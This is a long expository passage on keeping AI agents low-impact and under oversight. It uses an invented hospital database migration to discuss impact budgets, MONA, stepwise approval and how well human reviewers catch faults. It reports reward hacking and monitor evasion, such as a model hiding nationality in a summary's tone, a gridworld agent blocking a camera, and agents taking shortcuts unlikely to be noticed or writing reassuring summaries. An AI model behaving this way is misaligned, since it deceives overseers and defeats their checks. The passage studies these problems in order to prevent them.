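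Suppose the hospital staff use the impact of moving one database as their unit and set N = 5, expecting five moves before the first checkpoint. If the task score still rises evenly over all 200 databases, the earlier all-or-nothing problem returns. The agent does nothing until N exceeds 200, and then it has enough budget for the whole job.

The staff can fix this by scoring each step separately, so that u rises from 0 to 1 over the five databases in that step. Each move then adds 0.2. With N = 5, each move's gain equals its penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer working to idling. With N = 6, it moves all five and scores 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. A sixth move would add nothing to the task score, so the agent stops.

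The staff would then renew this budget 39 times, which is different from raising N. Forty steps at N = 6 allow up to 240 units in total, but the agent would never choose a single action worth 60 units, whereas it might with one budget of 240.

### Starting small and raising N

Nobody knows in advance which N will make a new agent useful. Turner advises starting with a very small value, increasing it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent is useful enough. Raising N further adds unnecessary risk, because the designers can't tell what new plans N + 1 will allow until they try it.

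Starting with a small budget also helps if the agent has bad goals. Such an agent might act modestly while people are watching and save most of a large budget for later, but a tiny budget leaves it very little to save. Turner expects that it would do its best with what it had rather than hold back to help a later version of itself with a larger budget.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that people could easily abuse this procedure by reasoning greedily. If N = 20 was fine and the agent did more than it had at N = 19, people will be tempted to try N = 21, and no single increase will look reckless. This could happen even without commercial pressure to enlarge the budget.

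Turner accepts the objection but sees no reliable way to find the lowest workable and safe budget automatically without building in human values. He still prefers gradual increases to a design with no adjustable number, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate. Increasing N at least lets the designers learn from experience.

That seems a fair defence of an adjustable N, but it doesn't address Demski's worry about the people adjusting it. Their judgment of what is "useful enough" tends to drift once the agent is working. The hospital could write down its stopping point beforehand, such as five databases moved correctly in one night, and require a separate decision to go beyond it.

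It is also possible that no N is both safe and useful. A commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that people might be comfortable with the paperclip machine and a little more likely to switch the agent off after it did anything else. Every useful action would then change the agent's chances of survival and so incur a large penalty. The commenter added that a rule giving every action a penalty of 1.01 would meet almost all of Turner's requirements for a good impact measure, even though the agent would never do anything.

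### How behaviour jumps as the budget grows

Turner later proved several results about what an agent does as its designers relax the penalty. Write B for the budget, N × ImpactUnit. Suppose plan b has a higher task score than plan a and also a larger impact I. The agent starts to prefer b when:

B > (I_b − I_a) / (u_b − u_a)

The right-hand side is the extra impact divided by the extra task score. As the budget rises, the agent keeps the same plan between thresholds, switches abruptly to a different one at each threshold, and never returns to an earlier plan.

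Here are three invented plans for one night's work at the hospital. The careful plan is to copy the databases and leave the old versions running. The quick plan is to copy them and shut down the old versions. The reckless plan is to take over every administrator account so that nobody can interrupt the work. Impact is measured in units, so B equals N.

| Plan | Task score | Impact | Chosen under Turner's formula when N is | Chosen under a hard cap of N units when N is |
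|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 10 | Below 6 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 6 | 10 to 30 | 6 to 11 |
| Quick | 0.8 | 12 | 30 to 300 | 12 to 71 |
| Reckless | 1.0 | 72 | Above 300 | 72 or more |

Under the hard cap, the agent picks the highest task score it can get without exceeding N units. It becomes useful at a lower N than under the formula, but also reckless at a much lower N. Turner prefers the formula partly because it tends to require a higher N before the agent chooses a catastrophic plan. The hospital could use both, with N = 60 in the formula and an external meter that stops all work at 15 units. The agent would choose the quick plan, and the meter would limit the damage if the agent had misjudged its impact.

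In the table, moving from careful to quick and moving from quick to reckless each add 0.2 to the task score, but the first adds 6 units of impact and the second adds 60. Anyone who looked only at the task score would see two equal improvements. Turner proves that, in general, each switch adds more impact per point of task score than the one before. If the budget grows without limit, the agent eventually behaves as though it had no penalty.

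### Choosing a safe budget on the first try

In practice, nobody can list every plan. Turner shows that four estimates can be enough: the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan (I_cat), the largest impact of any satisfactory plan worth considering (I_ok), and the lowest and highest task scores that count as satisfactory (u_low and u_high). They give two limits:

- a satisfactory plan becomes the agent's choice by B = I_ok / (u_high − u_low) at the latest
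- a catastrophic plan cannot become its choice before B = (I_cat − I_ok) / (1 − u_low)

If the second number is larger than the first, any budget between them is safe. For the hospital, the first number is 12/0.2 = 60 and the second is (72 − 12)/0.4 = 150, so the staff could set N = 100 on the first night and get the quick plan. The actual thresholds in the table are 10 and 300, so both estimates are cautious.

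The gap also determines how fast the staff can raise N if they prefer to start low. Here the second limit is 2.5 times the first, so doubling N each time could not skip the safe range. This partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's fear of going from useless to dangerous in one adjustment. The starting point must also be safe, however, and the ratio does not guarantee that. Turner suggests starting with the impact of one paperclip and increasing the budget by that amount each time.

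This method depends on the impact measure scoring catastrophes far higher than ordinary work. Suppose the measure gave the reckless plan only 24 units, twice as many as the quick one. The limits would then be 60 and 30, which is the wrong order, and they would guarantee nothing. The agent would switch to the reckless plan as soon as N passed 60. Turner concedes that people will still have to estimate the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts informally, but he thinks it is the right quantity to estimate.

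Naiff and Goel doubt that tuning will go this well. Lowering the penalty until the agent becomes useful depends on a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a usable range in between. They warn that this range may be hard to find and may change over time. At the hospital, a new password policy or a newly connected pharmacy system could change I_cat between steps, so an N that was safe for step 3 might not be safe for step 30.

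Naiff and Goel also point out that people may leave the safe range without noticing. The agent might foresee a long-term effect of its plan that its overseers do not, and its work would look fine to anyone checking it. For this reason, they consider choosing the penalty weight an open problem even if the impact measure is correct. Turner's inequalities don't help here, because the overseers would have put the wrong impacts into them.

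### What experiments show about tuning

Gridworld experiments by Turner and colleagues provide a little evidence for gradual tuning. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), they varied the penalty weight λ, where a smaller λ works like a larger budget. In the world with the crate, side effects began to appear at small values of λ. The paper concludes that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

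At the other end, the cut-off was exact, and the agent never finished the task with λ above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equalled the scale that the researchers divided it by, and the agent's reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. This is the same arithmetic as the bound on single actions. A practical problem is that the penalty came from the episode ending, not from damage to the crate.

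Researchers can test every setting in a gridworld and see which ones cause damage. The hospital can't try 20 values of N on live patient records, although it could test them on a copy. Overman and Bayati criticize AUP for lacking a principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. Their method has a mathematical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it learns the right weight partly from harmful choices the agent has already made. For actions that could destroy a patient's only record, the staff would have to set the limit before the agent makes any mistakes.

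## Dividing a large goal into steps

A budget of 5 units works for moving the hospital's databases because each one can move separately. If the staff end the project after step 10, the 50 databases already moved still work in the new system. Switching off the old system can't be divided this way, because every ward loses the option of going back to the old records at the same moment. If the switch-off measures 60 units, renewing a budget of 5 units twelve times doesn't help, because the whole switch-off has to fit within one step's budget.

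### Which goals divide

Stepwise approval needs a chain of states leading from the present to the goal, and the chain has to meet two conditions:

- getting from each state to the next uses no more than one budget
- people could leave the world in any of these states if they refused to go on

The switch-off doesn't meet the budget condition, but the staff may be able to change that. They could disconnect the 15 wards one at a time, which spreads the 60 units over steps of 4 units each. They could also keep the old system readable for a month, so that switching it off later has less impact. If neither works, they can switch the system off themselves, or give the switch-off its own budget after a separate review.

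Some goals can be divided into low-impact steps that have little value on their own. An agent might rewrite the hospital's login software through hundreds of small edits, none of which is useful until the last one is in place. If the staff score each step by its immediate results, the early steps score nothing, and an agent with an impact penalty would score higher by doing nothing. Someone has to give the early steps credit for what they make possible later.

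### Bad places to stop

Small steps can also lead through states that are worse than both the start and the finish. In an extreme case, suppose each of the 200 databases sometimes needs data from every other one, and these links fail between the old system and the new. After the agent has moved k databases, k × (200 − k) links are broken.

| Steps completed | Databases moved | Broken links |
|---|---|---|
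| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 975 |
| 10 | 50 | 7,500 |
| 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 40 | 200 | 0 |

If the budget only counts moves, every step uses the same 5 units. But if the staff refuse to continue after step 20, doctors will have prescriptions in one system and allergies in the other. The staff can still refuse, but refusing would do harm, so they might approve the next step even when something looks wrong.

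Moving the databases in a better order can remove the problem. If they form 40 groups of five and query only others in their own group, the agent can move one group per step. This breaks at most six links during a step and leaves none broken at any checkpoint.

The budget must therefore be large enough for the agent to reach the next safe stopping place, and small enough that people could accept the damage from one bad step. If no budget meets both conditions, the goal can't be divided into acceptable steps, at least not along that route.

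### Low-impact plans with high-impact beginnings

The same thing can happen within a single move. To copy a database cleanly, the agent may have to take it offline for ten minutes. The completed move changes very little. But an inaction rollout that starts once the database is offline assumes the agent does nothing more, so the database stays offline. If that outage measures 30 units and the completed move measures 1, an agent with a budget of 5 can't begin.

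One of Turner's open questions about AUP concerns plans that have a low overall impact but begin with high-impact actions. An AUP agent seems to need a convoluted method to carry them out. For instance, it could use a single command to run a script that takes the database offline, copies it and restores it. A rollout from that command includes the restoration, so the penalty is about 1 unit. The script would also finish the job if the agent failed halfway, but it would be another small subagent for the staff to monitor.

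In one of Turner's early gridworlds, an agent had to reach its goal without running over a dog. Stepping into the dog's path incurred a penalty because the prediction assumed the agent would then stand still there. The agent waited until its planning period was nearly over and then crossed. A hospital agent that behaved the same way might leave its most delicate moves until just before a checkpoint.

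Measuring the whole plan at once would give 1 unit and let the agent start. Turner objects that an agent scored this way may evaluate its plan differently once it is partway through. The measure would also miss the damage if someone switched the agent off while the database was offline, a risk Turner wants an impact measure to count. A reasonable compromise for stepwise approval is to allow states like an offline database during a step but never at a checkpoint. The staff would still need a rollback plan in case they had to stop the agent mid-step.

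### Dividing one move between two agents

Firing a laser at an asteroid can't be divided into steps, so the asteroid design described earlier divides the information instead. Each of two AIs supplies one coordinate, assuming that the other's will be scrambled. Armstrong and Levinstein look for loopholes of this kind because designers often know the large effect they want much more clearly than all the effects they want to prevent.

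Armstrong later found a serious flaw. The AI responsible for the horizontal coordinate could build a robot that gives the right number if the other answer is scrambled and does something else if it isn't. The AI's penalty covers only the scrambled case, so the robot has to be harmless only then. In reality the other answer arrives intact, so the penalty doesn't limit what the robot does.

Armstrong thinks that a robot which is harmless in the scrambled case is probably harmless in general, since the AI can't foresee every situation the robot will meet. This holds only if the robot behaves the same way in both cases, so he suggests keeping any trace of the difference between them out of its programming. The AI would lose points if a superintelligent observer could work out from its output that the other AI's message mattered. Armstrong said the idea still had problems to solve.

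A reader pointed out another weakness, which doesn't involve a robot. An AI that plans as though the asteroid will hit can ignore whatever would happen afterwards. It might start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, selling only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived. If the laser then stops the asteroid, the investors will survive and want their money back, which the AI's plan didn't take into account.

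The design also gives people little to review between the two contributions, because each coordinate is harmless without the other. Having a person press the switch seems simpler and safer for the hospital's switch-off.

### Submitting the whole plan first

When a goal can be divided into steps, somebody has to know how the steps fit together. The agent could submit the whole plan before it starts. The staff could then see what the early steps are for, notice the 10,000 broken links that step 20 would leave, and ask for a different order. But a 40-step plan contains guesses about step 30, and a very capable agent might submit a plan that no reviewer can follow.

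A whole plan should also help the staff give the agent as few permissions as possible. If they grant permissions one step at a time, the agent could collect more than the whole job requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows, using Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. Each workflow had two to eight operations within a single Google programming interface.

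Choosing the narrowest sufficient permission at each step produced the smallest set for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Xu also tried choosing the widest minimal permission at each step, where a permission is minimal if no alternative allows only some of the same operations. Even this exceeded the whole-workflow minimum in only 5.5% of cases.

Planning ahead therefore saves few permissions, at least with Google's narrow, nested ones. Xu could not run the same test on Microsoft's table because it lacks the necessary structure. An agent doing a hospital job that uses several services might collect more permissions.

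Choosing permissions for a single step can be harder. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent can use either a permission covering 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or one covering 565 operations, 61 of which change something, so neither is simply the smaller. Xu found that between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks built from Microsoft's table had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of tasks built from Google's groupings of related operations. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The staff could also withdraw permissions at each checkpoint, so that the agent never holds them all at once.

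### Proposing one step at a time

The agent could instead propose only its next step and wait for an answer. Each proposal is short enough to check, and the plan can change as results come in. But the agent may be choosing each step with later steps in mind, while the staff see only the current one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study a version of this problem they call multi-step reward hacking. An agent gets a high score through a strategy its designers don't want, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that score but not enough on their own. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the example of an automated security system that narrows its alert criteria to avoid false alarms. Each adjustment is defensible, but together they make the system less and less able to detect new attacks.

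Scoring every step does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does. They gave it two tasks with two turns each and rewarded both turns.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem described in ordinary language, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld.

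In the loan task, the model rewrote an application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary, so the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income".

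A reviewer who checked these turns separately would have seen correct tests and a summary that didn't mention nationality. This is the main danger in letting the agent propose one step at a time without disclosing its full plan.

### Letting the agent optimize only the current step

People can also keep the long plan and leave the agent to do well only on the step in hand. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Their steps are single actions or turns, much shorter than the hospital's. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximize the reward for its current action plus all the rewards it expects later:

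r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. With MONA, the agent maximizes only this:

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, because the overseer gives it credit for useful preparation. But it has no reason to prepare for something the overseer wouldn't recognize as useful. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the result as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

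The overseer does not have to write out the whole plan. In the strictest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues think this is usually too restrictive. They expect the overseer will often do better by judging how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without watching what the agent does next.

They trained the same model on both tasks again with the same rewards, but later rewards no longer influenced earlier turns. In the programming task, its measured score was lower than before, but its code did better on the hidden tests. In the loan task, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

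The experiments also included a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the round. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect a reward for each of two boxes. Heath reports results from the data released with the original experiments and adds a version that replaces the perfect overseer with simple prediction models.

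| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned overseers, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that MONA still works with an imperfect overseer. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The agent also rarely did anything, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and thinks the main task now is to build learned overseers good enough to teach the agent something.

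Noise in the overseer's judgement was less of a problem in the original gridworld experiments. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, the number of moves over which it optimized its reward. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer was noisier. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that gave strong performance without cheating.

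### What MONA costs and where it stops working

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies that its overseers can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. The three experiments provide little evidence about this drawback, because the extra reward in each came from cheating.

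In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring. They made an exception for cases where people cannot tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch every one. A hospital agent that can delete a patient's only record might well fall under this exception.

MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers therefore recommend steps that are small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, such steps might have to be extremely short, which could leave too little time to reach a safe stopping place before each checkpoint. The hospital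 could avoid this problem by having people check individual actions within a step, but that would take more of their time.

The method removes a reason to learn long-range schemes, but it cannot guarantee that an agent has no such schemes, because a model may have picked up goals from other parts of its training. The language-model tasks in the experiments also had only two turns each, far fewer than a project with 40 steps and many actions in each step would need.

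The approval must also not depend on the outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, for the frozen model to detect. Hospital staff rightly look at outcomes at each checkpoint to decide whether to stop. But if they also trained the agent by rewarding step 3 for the success of step 40, they would be using ordinary reinforcement learning again.

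## Reviewing a step before approving the next

When a step ends, the agent stops and staff must decide what happens next, including whether it gets another 5 units. To decide, they need to see what it did and notice anything wrong. In several experiments from 2026, people often missed faults that researchers had planted.

### What the reviewers need to see

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the basic logic of approval. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit decision that somebody has recorded. For the hospital, the information could fit on one page. Here is an invented page for step 12:

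| Entry | Step 12 |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Moved 4 databases and changed a password that the pharmacy also uses |
| Impact | Predicted 4 units, measured 5 |
| What the staff can still undo | The moves until Friday, when the old copies expire; the password at any time |
| Next step | Move 5 databases, including the allergy records; predicted impact 5 units |
| Change since the start | 59 databases moved, 60 units used; opening a record takes 2.1 seconds, up from 1.2 |

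The first entry should not come only from the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. In one attempt at a shopping task, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A hospital agent's statement that a database arrived complete could be wrong in the same way, so the staff should count the records in the new system themselves.

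The page should also describe each command's effects, because commands can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A short command can start a long script that the approver never sees.

The staff can compare predicted and measured impact to judge how far to trust the agent's next prediction. In step 12, the agent didn't foresee that it would have to change a password, so its impact penalty didn't cover the change. The staff should save each prediction before the step begins and take the measurement from a meter outside the agent. One underestimate means little, but if the agent underestimates its impact in most of the first 12 steps, its figure for step 13 is probably also too low.

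The entry on what the staff can undo needs to include a deadline. If they review step 12 on Saturday, they can still refuse step 13, but they can't restore the old copies because those are already gone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools make the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer.

Improving the review page doesn't guarantee more accurate reviews, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy was about the same. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Groups of 12 are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy,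 but the rise in confidence is a reason not to judge a review page by how much reviewers like it.

### The possible decisions

After reading the page, the staff can do one of five things:

- approve the next step as proposed, with another 5 units
- narrow it, by allowing fewer databases, a smaller budget or fewer methods
- pause, and keep the agent stopped while they find out more
- reverse some or all of the last step
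- end the project and leave the remaining databases in the old system

The password change in step 12 is a good reason to narrow the next approval. The staff could let the agent move the next five databases but forbid it to change any more passwords. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the staff refuse only a particular password change, the agent may reasonably try another route into the same account. Some products already offer more than yes or no. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so that the person can change the details before it goes ahead.

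A pause works only if the last step ended at a safe stopping place. Reversing a step needs more care, because the wards may already depend on the moved databases. The staff should treat a reversal as a step of its own, with a budget and a review. If nobody answers, the agent should stay stopped, and its permissions should end with the step.

Approving a step is nearly always the option that takes the least work, and this probably affects what people choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions and to discount evidence against them. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If the hospital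 staff can approve a step with one click but have to fill in a form to narrow it, they will presumably approve some steps they should have narrowed.

### How often people approve

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

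A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This is mildly encouraging, because a plan is closer to what the hospital staff would review at a checkpoint. But some of those users may have wanted a different design without having seen any danger in the plan.

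People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Anthropic adds that part of the rise in sessions without manual approval may come from people changing a default setting they didn't like.

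Some people stop reviewing because there is too much to review. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had turned on a mode that automatically approves every request. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Many other systems depend on people in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use. In 68% of them, the agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, though these steps are much shorter than the hospital's. 74% of the systems rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

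### What reviewers miss

Anthropic also tested approval directly. It paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with Claude Code, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue.

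These results support the case for a product that Anthropic was promoting, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so hospital staff would have more reason to be careful. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a fault in a migrated database could be much harder to see.

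When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of the automatic checker had let through, it found that the checker had usually detected the danger but got wrong what the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent to a larger one. A hospital reviewer who has approved 29 similar-looking steps could make the same mistake at step 30. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

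Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied faults that are harder to see. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%). After seeing how their first solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round (51.4%).

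Participants' confidence didn't indicate whether they had missed something. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left a defect unfixed. Time was a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Hospital managers would therefore learn more from checking what a reviewer tested, and for how long, than from asking how sure the reviewer was.

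A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but most of the hospital's 40 steps will probably be correct, so its reviewers would often be looking for a fault after a long run of correct steps.

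In another experiment, Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

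Yan's participants were using a simulation, and some of the excessive actions could have seemed helpful. For instance, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three versions of the system Yan tested, including one that blocked fewer of the excessive actions.

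### The chance that a fault gets through

Suppose each of the hospital's 40 steps has a 2% chance of a serious hidden fault, and reviewers catch 90% of these faults. (They also review the fortieth step, and they repair whatever they catch before going on.) The chance that a given step has a fault and passes review is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one faulty step passes is:

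1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7%

Without review, the risk would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so reviewers this good remove most of it. But the result depends heavily on the 90%, and the people in the experiments did much worse.

| Faults that reviewers catch | Source of the rate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumption | 7.7% |
| 51.4% | Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 32% |
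| 27.8% | Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 44% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 50% |
| 0% | No review | 55% |

The middle rows are not forecasts for a hospital, because trained staff with a checklist and a whole morning could do far better than people approving code between other tasks. But the hospital can't assume they will. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, including its timing and the ways it can fail.

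The hospital could do this by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the reviewers find. It would need to plant many faults to get a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 18 out of 20, the standard 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 68% to 99%. The chance that a fault gets through all 40 steps would then be between about 1% and 23%.

More frequent reviews can make things worse if they tire the reviewers. Suppose the staff review after each of the 200 databases, and each database has a 0.4% chance of a fault. The expected number of faults is the same as before. If the reviewers still caught 90% of faults, the chance of missing at least one would still be about 7.7%. But if the extra reviews tired them so much that they caught only 50%, the chance would rise to 33%. This would be partly offset because each missed fault would affect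 fewer databases.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, a system that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The paper did not test this on people, but the result fits the decline that Anthropic measured during long sessions. The Singapore Consensus reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only higher-impact or more uncertain actions.

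### When errors are correlated

The 7.7% is based on the assumption that faults, and reviewers' failures to notice them, are independent from one step to the next. In practice, one mistaken assumption could spoil every step. For example, the agent might have a 2% chance of misreading the date format and, if it does, make the same mistake in all 40 steps.

If the reviewers have an independent 90% chance of noticing the mistake at each checkpoint, it is easier to deal with than scattered faults. It would get past the first two reviews only 1% of the time, so the staff would nearly always catch it within the first ten databases.

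But suppose that the reviewers' checklist either reveals wrong dates every time or never does, and there is a 10% chance that it never does. The reviewers still catch 90% of such mistakes on average. The chance that any faulty step passes falls from 7.7% to 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, but if one passes, all 40 do, and all 200 databases have the wrong dates. The average number of faulty steps that pass is still 0.08, but correlation has replaced small failures with a rarer, total one, which is the kind that the budget was supposed to prevent.

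Correlation also makes a second reviewer less useful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of faults would together miss 1%, and the chance of at least one fault getting past review over 40 steps would fall to 0.8%. If the second reviewer runs the same checks and misses the same faults, that chance stays at 7.7%.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and only 8% in the hardest. If half of the hospital's faults were like the easiest task and half like the hardest, one reviewer would miss 58.5% of them. Two reviewers who worked independently on each fault would both miss 45%, more than the 34% found by squaring 58.5%, because most people fail on the hard ones.

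Varying the checks therefore helps more than adding people. One reviewer could compare record counts while another opens a few patients' files on the wards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. Someone other than the hospital's project manager, who wants to finish on time, would then sign off each step. The paper also suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, and auditing past decisions.

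### Approval incentives

The 2% fault rate may also depend on the reviewers. If the agent can predict the review, it may avoid actions the reviewers would object to. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, calls this an approval incentive and derives it from AUP. An agent that is switched off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so AUP penalizes any action that changes the chance of a switch-off.

Suppose an agent has the budget from the paint example, where N × ImpactUnit is 0.5, and could pursue each auxiliary goal perfectly while it is running. Suppose also that the staff will switch it off if they notice it taking a certain shortcut, but not for any other reason. Leaving aside the shortcut's other effects, the scaled penalty is the chance that they notice, divided by 0.5. If that chance is 90%, the penalty is 1.8, which is over the limit of 1, so the agent never takes the shortcut. At 13.6%,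 the rate for Anthropic's testers, the penalty is 0.27, and the agent will take the shortcut if it adds more than that to the task score. At 1%, the penalty is 0.02.

Turner accepts this limit. He expects an AUP agent to do small bad things only when it is practically sure that people won't find out. How sure it has to be depends on the budget. With the paint example's very coarse unit, a 13.6% chance of discovery may not deter it. With a total budget of 0.006, which is closer to a few paperclips, even a 1% chance gives a penalty of 1.67 and rules the shortcut out. Raising the budget to get more work done also weakens the approval incentive.

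The penalty should also discourage cover-ups, because hiding a fault that the staff are about to find would raise the agent's chance of staying on. It has no such effect on harm that the staff would never have noticed. So approval incentives work best on the faults that reviewers are good at catching, and the faults that remain are likely to be harder to see than average. A catch rate that the hospital measured with ordinary planted faults would then be too optimistic.

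In Turner's design, the incentive also requires the people in charge to promise to leave the agent running until the planning period ends, the agent reports that its impact unit has fallen to zero, or they see bad behaviour. Without this promise, the agent's chance of staying on depends less on how it behaves. The promise fits awkwardly with checkpoints, because the staff should be free to end the project for any reason, including a change in the hospital's plans. They could perhaps promise to leave the agent switched on but idle when they end a project for a reason other than bad behaviour.

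In a later post, TurnTrout adds that people must still be able to switch the agent off, which they can do as long as it hasn't gained power over them. All this assumes that the agent actually chooses its actions with AUP. A language model that has learned to expect a review might instead learn to write a reassuring summary. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which harmless-looking summaries exploit reviewers' automation bias.

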